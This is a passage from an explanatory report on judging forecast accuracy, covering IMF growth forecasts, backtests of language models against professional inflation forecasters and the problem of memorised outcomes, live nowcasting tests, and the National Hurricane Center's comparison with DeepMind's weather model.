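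Hellwig's explanation is that the IMF's country economists overfit, much as a complicated trading rule does. They read too much into recent events and too little into the tendency of growth to return to average. To measure this, Hellwig regressed actual growth $y$ on the forecast $\hat y$:

$$y = \alpha + \beta\,\hat y + \eta$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the forecasts are neither too far from the average nor too close to it, apart from any constant bias. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a forecast 2 points above average implies expected growth only 1 point above average. Hellwig found that five-year-ahead forecasts for low-income countries needed to move almost halfway towards the average. For advanced economies, Hellwig found no systematic overfitting in annual growth rates.

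Hellwig's small statistical model did better than both the IMF and the global average. It used eight candidate predictors, including income per person and recent growth but nothing about exports, and shrank weak predictors towards zero. In pseudo out-of-sample tests, it beat the IMF at all but the shortest horizons, and significantly at five years. Low-income countries accounted for the gains. Beating the IMF at five years is evidently possible with little information, which makes the Rome group's claim more plausible but its achievement less remarkable.

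Celasun and colleagues, also writing for the IMF, used a different naive rule, each country's own average growth up to the forecast date. They found the following for 2004–2017:

- For forecasts of the current year, the IMF's MSE was below about 0.6 times that of the naive rule in three-quarters of economies.
- Three to five years ahead, the naive rule was more accurate in close to half of them.
- The IMF's typical forecast was about 0.5 points too high at three to five years, and for a quarter of countries it was more than 1 point too high.

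These figures leave out 2009 and years of major disaster or cross-border conflict, on the grounds that nobody could have forecast them. They therefore overstate the IMF's accuracy for anyone who relied on its forecasts every year. For the current and next year, the IMF's forecasts were about as accurate as the average of the private forecasts that Consensus Economics, a survey firm, collects.

Part of the optimism in IMF growth forecasts comes from what the IMF tries to predict. Hellwig notes that its economists are told to forecast the most likely outcome under a given set of policies, not the average outcome. Growth has occasional collapses and few equally large booms, so the average falls below the most likely value. A forecaster who correctly predicts the most likely outcome will therefore overpredict growth on average, and a test based on squared errors will penalise the overprediction.

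An earlier study, de Resende's *An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth* (2014), was more favorable to the IMF. It examined forecasts three to five years ahead for 1990–2012 and found that they met basic standards of efficiency for 70–80% of member countries, with no bias built into the way the IMF makes them. Forecasts can use the available information efficiently and still be little better than an average if growth is mostly unpredictable at that range.

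### The authors' replies and their advance forecast

The Rome group's best argument for the model is that combining its forecasts with the IMF's could reduce error, even if the model doesn't beat the IMF. The 2018 abstract reports that the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, and Sapienza University of Rome's *Forecasting Economic Growth with Complex Systems Physics* presents this as a reason to combine the forecasts. With uncorrelated errors, no bias in either forecast, and the RMSEs of 2.60 and 3.05 from the 2017 table, an equal average would have an RMSE of 2.00, 23% below the better forecaster's.

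Uncorrelated errors would be surprising, because both forecasts miss the same unforeseen recessions, which should push their errors in the same direction. The Federal Reserve staff's errors, for example, had a correlation of about 0.92 with private forecasters'. Angelini and colleagues note, however, that the 2018 paper found a benefit from combining the forecasts. A test on later years would show whether the benefit lasts.

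Pietronero and colleagues add that their method uses far less data than the IMF and applies one procedure to every country, so anyone can reproduce it. The IMF relies on a separate team and special assumptions for each country. Reproducibility is an advantage for an auditor, who can rerun the model on any past date but not a committee's judgement.

The group published one forecast in advance, in September 2017, when Pietronero and colleagues wrote that China could expect "still some years of fast growth" because its fitness was high for its income. They disagreed with the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, who had argued that such long booms usually end abruptly. According to official figures, China's economy grew by a little over 5% a year from 2017 to 2022 despite the pandemic, just above the 5% that Pietronero and colleagues treat as fast. The forecast was right in direction,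 but it gave no growth rate or end date, so its error cannot be measured and compared with the IMF's. Yirka's article also credits the models with predicting China's boom in 2015. In Angelini and colleagues' later backtests, every version forecast slower growth for China than occurred.

### Other growth models and agent-based models

A growth model from Colorado was tested by its developers on forecasts three to five years ahead, the horizons at which Celasun and colleagues found the IMF weakest. Beating the IMF there would mean little unless the model also beat a forecast that simply used each country's past average growth.

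Unlike a two-variable model, an agent-based model simulates an economy from the bottom up, with individual households, firms and banks that follow rules of behaviour. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues built one for Austria with millions of agents and described it in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2023). They reported that in pseudo out-of-sample tests it could compete with standard models, including a vector autoregression, which predicts several variables from their joint past, and a model of the kind that central banks derive from economic theory.

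That result doesn't show that the model beats an institution, because the benchmarks were other models, not the published forecasts of the IMF or Austria's central bank. A comparison with those forecasts would need the data as they stood when the forecasts were made. The simulation depends on detailed tables of what each industry buys from the others, which statistical agencies can take about three years to publish. Since the simulation covers a single country, each additional quarter adds only one outcome at each forecast horizon.

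## Language models against the Survey of Professional Forecasters

Outsiders who backtest a large language model can't delete the later data and estimate the model again, as an economist can with a growth model, because the developer has already trained it on text that includes the outcomes. The claim that language models forecast inflation better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters was first based on backtests with this flaw. The economists who ran one of the first of these backtests acknowledged the problem.

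### PaLM's lead over the Survey

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tested Google's language model PaLM. To avoid waiting years for new outcomes, they told PaLM to assume a past date, such as 15 February 2020, and to forecast US consumer price inflation for that quarter and the next four using only information available on that date. The dates matched the Survey's deadlines from early 2019 to early 2023. Because PaLM's answers varied from one request to the next, the economists collected 509 forecasts for each date and horizon, all in June 2023, and averaged them.

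PaLM's MSE was 3.02 and the Survey's was 5.70, a relative MSE of 0.53. The last column of the table, explained below, comes from the paper's appendix.

| Forecasts made in | Number with known outcomes | Survey MSE | PaLM MSE | PaLM MSE at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 2020 | 20 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 4.83 |
| 2021 | 20 | 14.97 | 7.21 | 15.77 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
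| 2023 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| All | 75 | 5.70 | 3.02 | 5.80 |

The Survey was slightly better for the current quarter, and PaLM's MSE was 43% to 59% lower one to four quarters ahead. But 77% of the total gap in squared error comes from the 2021 forecasts, which PaLM made for only four dates, so the result mostly reflects that PaLM underestimated one surge in inflation by less than the Survey did.

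Part of that advantage may have an innocent cause, which is that PaLM's forecasts stayed close to recent inflation. By one measure in the study, they moved about 1% of the way back to a long-run level each quarter, while the Survey's moved about 47%. A forecast that inflation will stay roughly where it is will do well while inflation keeps rising. The study doesn't include a naive forecast, so its results can't separate the effect of this persistence from skill.

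The lead also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The main results use PaLM's default of 0.7. At zero, where the model gives its most probable answer, PaLM's MSE rose to 5.80 and the lead disappeared. The choice of prompt matters too. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici found theirs by trial and error, looking for a short one that gave stable answers. Those are better criteria than accuracy, but a reader can't tell how the rejected prompts would have scored.

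As far as the researchers could tell, PaLM's training text ran almost to the day of the test, so they describe most of its forecasts as effectively in-sample. They argue that PaLM still seemed to follow the instruction to forecast as if from an earlier date. When told to pretend that it was January 2020, it answered that Queen Elizabeth II was alive. Its forecasts for February 2020 showed no sign of the pandemic. When asked for past inflation, it reproduced the official figures closely, but its forecasts differed considerably from them, which suggested that it wasn't just recalling the answers.

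The first quarter of 2023, the latest in the table, was the only one for which PaLM's recall of actual inflation was clearly off. PaLM's forecast for that quarter, as of February 2023, missed by about 1.7 percentage points, while the Survey's missed by about 0.14. A single forecast is weak evidence, but this is what one would expect if memory had helped PaLM with the earlier quarters.

Others tend to leave out the caveat when they retell the result. The Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* cites the study as showing that language models can estimate inflation trends more accurately than professional analysts. Alongside that claim, it mentions the drawback that nobody can see how the model reaches its forecasts. It notes that such models are less reliable on data outside their training set only in its conclusion, and in general terms.

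The bank then copied the design for Czech inflation one year ahead, with 19 forecast dates from 2019 to 2023. OpenAI's o1 had an RMSE of 5.28 points, compared with 5.48 for the bank's core model, 6.19 for Grok 2, another language model, and 6.63 for financial market analysts. o1's MSE was 7% lower than the core model's. Its advantage came from the quarters of high inflation. As inflation returned to the 2% target, o1's RMSE was 1.81 and the core model's was 0.50. The experiment, which the bank presents as a first one, has the same weakness as the original.

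### ChatGPT and inflation that nobody knew yet

In the hourly test described in the first section, Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo nearly the same prompt but asked about the future. They compared the monthly average of its nowcasts with the Cleveland Fed's. For contrast, they ran a backtest covering January 2019 to April 2024.

The backtest has two parts because the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it is said to have no training data, falls within the period the backtest covers. OpenAI gave the cutoff as April 2023 when it announced GPT-4 Turbo, and as December 2023 in later documentation. Alam and colleagues used April 2023.

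| Test | Months | ChatGPT MSE | Cleveland Fed MSE | Relative MSE | Wrong direction: ChatGPT | Wrong direction: Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest before the cutoff | Jan 2019 – Apr 2023 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest after the cutoff | May 2023 – Apr 2024 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Prospective test | May 2024 – Jun 2025 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

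The Cleveland Fed was more accurate than ChatGPT in all three periods, but its lead was much smaller in the months whose inflation figures ChatGPT could have memorised. In the prospective test, ChatGPT got the direction of change wrong slightly more than half the time.

A ratio below 1 means ChatGPT did better. The note to the published table has this backwards, but the paper's main text is correct. The largest ratio in the table, 12.8, comes from the 12-month backtest after the cutoff, so "12 times worse" does not describe the live test, where the ratio was 7.3.

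The ratios also exaggerate how much ChatGPT changed. Its MSE was almost the same in the first two periods, and the ratio jumped because the Cleveland Fed's MSE fell by about four-fifths as inflation calmed. Alam and colleagues argue, reasonably, that calmer inflation should have made ChatGPT's task easier too. But dividing by an MSE as small as 0.011 makes a modest gap look huge. In the prospective test, the typical miss was about 0.28 percentage points for ChatGPT and 0.10 for the Cleveland Fed.

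ChatGPT's longer forecasts, for one to twelve months ahead, stayed essentially the same regardless of when the model made them, because it had no internet access and so received no news. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the prompt, the forecasts changed more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

The clearest sign of leakage is in the backtest. When the prompt set the date to May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, 17.5% of the forecasts were exactly 8.6%, the headline figure that the US statistical agency first announced for May 2022. US inflation had not exceeded 5% in the ten years before May 2021, so no ordinary forecaster would have picked 8.6% so often. On the revised, seasonally adjusted data that Alam and colleagues use, inflation in May 2022 was 8.53%.

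### Why telling a model to forget doesn't work

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts the next word in a very large body of text. Thousands of articles repeat a number such as the inflation rate for May 2022, and later articles connect the events of 2021 with what followed. An instruction to ignore everything after a certain date changes the prompt but not the parameters.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much OpenAI's GPT-4o can recall when given only the name of a statistic and a date. For months before its October 2023 cutoff, its average error on the unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points. Its average error on the monthly change in US jobs was 0.00% over the ten years before the cutoff and 97.4% afterwards.

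GPT-4o was then told to ignore all information after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. Growth exceeded that rate about half the time. The model was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after, so the instruction made no difference. Both rates are far too high to come from forecasting. After its real training cutoff, the model was right only 40% of the time, but that figure probably covers only about five quarters, so it is weak evidence of GPT-4o's skill.

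PaLM's forecasts were nowhere near that accurate, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues explain why this doesn't show that it followed its instructions. An accurate answer could come from skill or from memory, while an inaccurate one could be an honest forecast or an imitation of what a forecaster of the time would have said, which the model can also have learned from its training text. The answers alone cannot distinguish these cases. Fine-tuning a model to forget has the same weakness, because the model may only learn not to reveal what it still remembers.

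Memory can also affect a model's judgement when the model recalls no numbers. If a researcher gives a model a 2007 article on housing and asks whether the tone is optimistic, a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may answer differently from one trained only on earlier text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if both models would give the same answer. Extracting a company's name from a document usually qualifies, but forecasting doesn't. Neither does picking out "risks" from an old report, because later events determine which risks seem important.

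In *Total Recall?* (2025), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane, Karra and Soto asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for historical statistics. For the 2010s, the model's RMSE was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth. When they asked for the fully revised GDP figure, the answer was best described as a mixture, with a weight of about 0.6 on the revised figure and 0.4 on the first official one. A model simulating a forecaster in 1995 would therefore start from GDP figures that partly reflect later revisions.

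Crane and colleagues also checked whether information about the next quarter influenced the model's recall of a given quarter. They told the model to use nothing from after the quarter it was recalling, then compared its errors with the following quarter's surprise (actual growth minus the Survey's forecast). If the model had followed the instruction, the two should be unrelated. They were unrelated in a simple regression, but once the regression included current and past growth and the Survey's forecast, the surprise helped to predict the model's errors. Crane and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence of look-ahead bias.

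When they told the model to forecast one quarter ahead without later information, it was only modestly less accurate than when it could use that information, and often somewhat more accurate than the Survey. They decline to conclude that it is a better forecaster. They also point out that accuracy alone can't prove leakage, because a good forecaster might beat the Survey without it. That is a fair point in favour of the PaLM result, but it means the backtest can't settle the question either way.

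Tests such as the one about Queen Elizabeth are weak because, as Alam and colleagues note, a model can easily recognise and exclude a famous event, such as an election result or the pandemic, but has more trouble excluding ordinary economic figures.

### Tests for hidden memory

Since nobody can see directly what a model is using, economists have designed tests that look for its effects. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, two economists at the Bank of Russia, change the date in a prompt and keep everything else the same. One of their prompts works like this:

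1. The prompt tells the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002, apart from the statistics supplied.
2. It sets the date to May 2005 and gives the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), GDP growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). It then asks for the interest rate a year later.
3. A second prompt gives the same cutoff and the same statistics, but sets the date to February 2030.
4. The researchers collect 100 answers to each prompt and compare the two distributions.

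A model that follows the instruction has the same information both times, so the distributions should match. If they differ, the model is probably drawing on what it has learned about 2005 and 2006. In one example, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, answered the 2005 prompt with a forecast of 5.0%, citing the 1990s. The actual rate in mid-May 2006 was 5.0%. A single correct answer could come from good reasoning, so the test needs a distribution of answers.

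A second version of the test, which moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, also detects a different problem that Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. For a date inside its training data, a model has been trained on speeches, policy debates and news from the months before the forecast, but for next month it has none of that unless someone supplies it. A backtest can therefore overstate a model's future accuracy even if the model never uses later information.

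Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed both tests, which covered 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. Failure doesn't prove leakage, because a model might react to the year 2030 for some other reason, such as its frequent appearance in science fiction. In a check for this, the models received a cutoff near their release and varying future dates. Their forecasts changed much less than they did between real and fake dates.

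Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure the model's memory separately for each forecast. They give the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer that it doesn't know. The measure, $L$, is the probability the model assigns to "up" plus the probability it assigns to "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% after the announcement of a government loan, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

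They then regress the actual return $Y$ on the model's forecast $\hat\mu$, on $L$, and on the product of the two:

$$Y = a + b\,\hat\mu + c\,L + d\,(\hat\mu \times L) + \varepsilon$$

If $d$ is positive, the forecasts work better where the model remembers more, which suggests that memory explains some of their performance. When Llama forecast share prices from news headlines, a one-step improvement in its signal was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. A one-standard-deviation increase in $L$ added about a third to that effect. In 2024, after the model's cutoff, both $L$ and the extra effect fell almost to zero. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and Gao and colleagues tested it on company data, not on inflation.

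Some studies do pass their own checks for memorization. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, had GPT-4o judge whether economic announcements were good or bad for a currency, without telling it the date. A trading strategy built on the answers had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7. When Izadyar asked the model to guess the year of each announcement, it was right 5.6% of the time, not much better than the 3.4% expected from random guesses over 29 years. Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier, and found no significant drop in the older model's relative performance over those two years. These results are reassuring, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that such tests can detect memorization but can't rule it out, because a different prompt might elicit it.

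### Masked names and models trained on dated text

Removing names and dates from a document doesn't always stop a model from remembering what happened next. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of an earnings call from the furniture company Ethan Allen, with every name, number, place and date removed. The model identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also identified every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Inflation forecasts are even harder to disguise, because few periods in US history resemble 2021.

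Another approach is to give the model the right information instead of trying to remove the wrong information. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) built profiles of the Survey's panellists and asked language models to forecast in their place, using real-time data and the panel's previous median forecasts. The simulated panel was more accurate than the real one in 63% to 81% of surveys for GDP and unemployment. But removing the panel's past medians from the prompt raised the average error by 53% to 757%. Much of the model's accuracy therefore came from the human panel's own forecasts, and Hansen and colleagues recommend using language models to support human forecasters, not to replace them. They also tested the method on 2024 data from after the training cutoff, but that year had only four surveys.

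The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. Roy and colleagues describe DatedGPT, which takes this approach, and Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Bryan Kelly and three co-authors, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion words or word fragments of chronologically filtered text. Training a new model for every forecast date is expensive, so these models are far smaller than commercial ones. If a small model does worse than the Survey, that doesn't show that a large one would, but if it does better, the result is much more credible than PaLM's.

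Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argue in *Large Language Models* (2024) that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. The simplest such design is to forecast only events after the model's training ended. Even then, the cutoff isn't sharp. Crane and colleagues found that Claude's errors roughly doubled over the year before its stated cutoff, presumably because less had been written about recent months. Eliseev and Seleznev prefer to start the test period at the model's release date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a short post-cutoff sample can't be used to check a long backtest, because it has too little power to detect even extensive memorisation.

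### What the two Federal Reserve studies leave open

ChatMacro doesn't show that the PaLM result was wrong, because it tested a different model against a different benchmark at a different horizon. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast covers only the current month, and PaLM had no lead over the Survey in the current quarter either. PaLM led at one to four quarters ahead, where Alam and colleagues report no MSE comparison with the Survey. They published all their forecasts, so someone could make that comparison, but the 14 months include only five of the Survey's deadlines.

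The study also can't show what newer models can do. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and it had to forecast inflation up to two years after its training data ended without internet access, conditions under which any economist would do badly.

### Live tests in 2026

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 with web search. The models made hourly nowcasts of 16 US economic indicators for official releases from December 2025 to May 2026. The main benchmark was the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, not the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and all the forecasts were for figures due within weeks or months.

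Their score measures how much a better forecast would have been worth to investors. For each release, they take the gap between the model's forecast and the Bloomberg median, and multiply it by the indicator's historical effect on share prices. This gives a predicted market move $\hat r_i$, which they compare with the actual move $r_i$ from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after:

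$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum r_i^2 - \sum (r_i-\hat r_i)^2}{\sum r_i^2 + \sum (r_i-\hat r_i)^2}$$

The Bloomberg median predicts no surprise and so no move, which gives it a score of 0. GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie, and the other three models scored below zero. A tie here is less impressive than a tie in MSE because share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release, and that noise enters both sums and pulls every score towards zero.

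The models did worst on inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall against the Bloomberg median. In simulated betting on the February and March figures, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg median both beat all four models on consumer prices. The Cleveland Fed had also beaten GPT-4 Turbo. The models did better on GDP, where three of them beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, though the New York Fed's beat all four. On unemployment, the best model beat the Chicago Fed. These results rest on little data, because many of the bets depended on the same outcome. GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets in its March GDP window, all on one GDP figure.

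The models also had later information than the economists. Bloomberg collects its estimates during the week before a release, while Zhao and colleagues score each model's last forecast before the figure comes out. GPT-5's forecast of March inflation stayed near 2.7% until 8 April, two days before the release, when it jumped to about 3%, close to the actual figure. New data on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting came out that day, and an economist who had already submitted an estimate might have missed both. Zhao and colleagues also ran three tests for whether the models had copied published forecasts found through web search, and saw no sign of it.

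Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in three setups in July and August 2026. It scored −0.080 with a plain prompt and −0.055 with a financial-analysis tool. A team of agents, in which one researched and another checked the result, scored +0.020, meaning its squared errors were about 4% lower than the Bloomberg median's. The plain prompt predicted surprises that were too large, averaging 0.97 on a standardised scale when the actual surprises averaged 0.62. The team's predicted surprises averaged 0.26, and it got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the plain prompt.

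A 54% success rate is barely enough to justify departing from the median at all. If every actual surprise has size $s$, and a forecaster predicts surprises of size $a$ and gets the direction right with probability $p$, its average gain in squared error over the median is

$$2as(2p-1) - a^2$$

This is positive only if $a$ is below $2s(2p-1)$, which is about 0.10 when $s = 0.62$ and $p = 0.54$. The team's $a$ is 0.26, so its positive score must come from being right about the larger or more market-moving surprises. That could be skill, but two months of releases are too few to rule out luck.

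## Hurricane tracks and Czech GDP: contests run by the institutions themselves

Outside researchers ran the live tests of GPT-5 and Claude, which covered a few months. Two institutions have run longer contests between models and their own forecasters. The US National Hurricane Center scored a Google DeepMind weather model alongside its own forecasts in 2025, and the Czech National Bank has compared a machine-learning model with its economists since 2023. In both contests, the models forecast events that had not yet happened, so they could not have memorised the answers.

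### How the hurricane centre keeps score

The centre issues a forecast every six hours, covering eight horizons from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Special advisories issued between these forecasts do not replace them in the scoring. After the storm, the centre compiles a "best track", a smoothed record of the storm's position and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and the intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

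The centre therefore produces both one of the competing forecasts and the best track used to score them. The room for bias looks small. As Cangialosi and colleagues explain, the best track can lie 5 to 10 miles or more from the storm's observed position, because the analysts deliberately remove short-lived wobbles. That could matter for 12-hour forecasts, where the average error is about 20 nautical miles, but it hardly matters at three days, when the error is about 80.

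A forecast counts only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast. If the centre predicts a hurricane for Friday and the storm dissipates on Thursday, the Friday forecast doesn't count.

Critics of CLIPER5, the no-skill formula used as the baseline for track forecasts, have proposed replacing it with an average of several good models. The centre replied with an unpublished study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the official forecast's errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. CLIPER5 is therefore a decent guide to how hard a season was to forecast at short range, but a poor one at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues concede that it is probably less useful for a single storm.

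To enter the comparison, a model must be available for at least two-thirds of the official forecasts at every horizon. The centre then drops any case that any of those models missed. DeepMind's model was not ready when the season began, so the 2025 comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

### The 2025 season

Physics-based weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern it, which takes a supercomputer. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of observations but applies patterns learned from decades of global weather data. It runs far faster, so its developers can produce an ensemble, a large set of slightly different forecasts. The centre scored the average of DeepMind's ensemble.

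The centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecasts of storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead. The table, calculated from their figures, gives the model's average error relative to the official forecast's on the same cases. A negative number means DeepMind's model was more accurate.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind speed | Eastern Pacific wind speed |
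|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −4% | +2% | +16% | +17% |
| 24 | −15% | +1% | +1% | +9% |
| 36 | −17% | −2% | −4% | +8% |
| 48 | −16% | −6% | −6% | +12% |
| 60 | −18% | −10% | −4% | +27% |
| 72 | −18% | −14% | 0% | +23% |
| 96 | −2% | −27% | +1% | +10% |
| 120 | +3% | −22% | +7% | +18% |

"Slightly" understates the Atlantic track result. At 48 hours the model's average error was 41.4 nautical miles, compared with 49.2 for the centre. The centre probably used the word because it plots skill scores. Measured against CLIPER5, the official forecast had a skill of 74% and DeepMind 78%, and lines four points apart look close on a chart. But the official forecast's remaining error was only 26% of CLIPER5's, so a four-point gain removes about a sixth of it.

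Other models were well behind. The best single physics model on Atlantic tracks that year, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had a 48-hour error of 65.2 miles. The best consensus, a blend that weights several models by past performance and corrects their biases, had an error of 52.5 miles.

DeepMind's lead on Atlantic tracks had almost gone at four days and had reversed at five, by which point only 59 cases were left. In the eastern Pacific the pattern ran the other way, with a tie at short range and a large lead at four and five days. The centre's own track forecasts there broke accuracy records at every horizon from 24 to 120 hours, so the model was beating the forecasters in one of their best years. (The storms were also somewhat easier than usual, since CLIPER5's errors were mostly 5–15% below their recent average.)

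The centre did better on wind speed, roughly matching DeepMind in the Atlantic and beating it at every horizon in the eastern Pacific. Of the 32 comparisons in the table, DeepMind had the lower error in 16, the centre in 15, and one was a tie. Someone could justify a headline for either side by choosing the ocean, quantity and horizon. The results support a narrower claim, that DeepMind was better on tracks at most horizons in both oceans.

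### How much one season can prove

Cangialosi and colleagues report no significance tests for these gaps. The 135 Atlantic cases at 48 hours overlap heavily and come from at most 11 storms, because the comparison leaves out two of the season's 13.

A crude check is to count how many storms each forecaster predicted better. If the two were equally good, each would win about half, and one would have to win at least 10 of 11 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The centre's report breaks down only its own errors by storm. These were low for the strong hurricanes Erin, Humberto and Melissa, and much larger for Imelda and Fernand. If DeepMind's lead came mostly from one or two of the difficult storms, it would be much weaker evidence than the averages suggest.

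Imelda shows how that could happen. According to Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the long-range models split into two groups for that storm, partly because Hurricane Humberto was close enough to influence its path. An ensemble average tends to fall between two such groups, which limits the worst miss even when few individual runs take the middle path.

Results from the eastern Pacific strengthen the evidence because they cover a different set of storms and DeepMind led there too, though at other forecast horizons. Results from a second season strengthen it more.

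### Rapid strengthening

The forecasts that matter most to people on the coast are often about sudden strengthening. The centre defines rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 knots in top wind speed within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they accounted for about 10% of all forecasts. This high share helps explain why wind-speed errors rose that year.

The centre scores these events with the critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts of rapid strengthening divided by the number of times it was forecast, occurred, or both. If ten storms strengthen rapidly and a forecaster predicts rapid strengthening for eight storms, six of them correctly, there are six hits, four misses and two false alarms, so the index is 6/12, or 0.5. The index excludes correct forecasts that a storm will not strengthen rapidly, because they are so numerous that they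 would dominate the score.

Over 2023–2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models in both oceans. In the Atlantic, they had lower wind-speed errors than the models at nearly every horizon when rapid strengthening was happening or forecast. In the eastern Pacific, some consensus blends and regional hurricane models did better than the official forecasts beyond 36 hours, but the samples were small. These results don't settle whether the official forecasts are better than DeepMind's model, which was available for only part of 2025.

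Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica at Category 5 in October 2025, is the only storm with a direct comparison. Reinhart, a senior specialist at the centre, reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and that the official wind-speed forecasts had lower errors than all the guidance up to 96 hours ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the centre forecast a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica.

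### Forecasters who could see the model

The centre's forecasters were looking at DeepMind's output while they wrote the forecasts it was compared with. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett describes 2025 as a season of experimentation in which forecasters began to use AI models as guidance as they gained experience. The centre had also worked with DeepMind to develop the model. Hogsett credits the AI models with settling early on Melissa's likely track and strength, so DeepMind's model may have contributed to the centre's success with that storm.

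A little algebra shows what this does to the comparison. Suppose a forecaster's own view of where a storm will be is $h$, the model's forecast is $m$, and the published forecast gives the model a weight of $w$. Measuring position along one line, say east to west, the published error is

$$e_o = (1-w)\,e_h + w\,e_m$$

If the forecaster alone would have been 60 miles too far east and the model is 40 miles too far east, giving the model a weight of one half puts the official forecast 50 miles off. The model then seems to be 10 miles better than the expert, when the real difference was 20. If the model is instead 40 miles too far west, the official forecast is only 10 miles off, and the expert seems 30 miles better than the model, even though the model had half the weight in that forecast.

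The 2025 figures show which published forecast was more accurate, but not how the centre would have done without DeepMind. The model may already have been helping. Over 2023–2025 the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as the best consensus blends, but in 2025 alone their 48-hour errors were 6% to 18% lower than those of the three main blends. Forecasters' reliance on a strong new model would explain that, but so would an unusually good year of judgement.

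The forecasters lost to a model whose predictions they could see and could have copied, but in its first season they had no track record for judging how far to trust it, and some AI models' forecasts did not reliably arrive on time. The centre also wants its forecasts to be steady, because people plan evacuations around them. It tries not to move the predicted track back and forth, even if that adds some error, whereas a model scored only on average distance has no such constraint.

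A better test of what the forecasters add would use the regression the Romers applied to the Federal Reserve, with the official forecast and the model's forecast as the two predictors. If the official forecast got no weight, the experts would be adding nothing to the model's track. The centre keeps all its forecasts in a database, so the test needs no new data. A cleaner but more expensive design would have some forecasters write down a track before seeing the AI guidance.

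Hogsett also says in the interview that verification over many storms shows the official forecast "surpassing any individual model forecast". According to the centre's own 2025 figures, this is not true for Atlantic tracks from 12 to 96 hours or eastern Pacific tracks from 36 hours on.

### The 2026 season and the backtests

DeepMind's lead on tracks continued into a second season. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that DeepMind's track error at five days was as much as 30% below the centre's. His figures run to 6 September and pool the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. They come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, rather than the official verification, which for 2025 was not published until the following March. The five-day gap in 2025 was 6%, for the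 Atlantic and eastern Pacific combined.

The 2026 season is the best evidence that the track result is real, because the claim was already on record when the season started and nobody could have chosen the storms to suit the model. But the pooled number doesn't show how much of the lead came from each ocean, and in 2025 the long-range lead was entirely in the Pacific. By September, Google was also showing a newer experimental system, WeatherNext 3, so the second season may not have tested the same model as the first.

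DeepMind and the centre have again been nearly tied on wind speed in 2026, with a consensus blend ahead of both. Lowry also says that DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii, jumped around before settling on an eastward track. DeepMind had the lower average error for the storm, but Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track sooner and with better timing.

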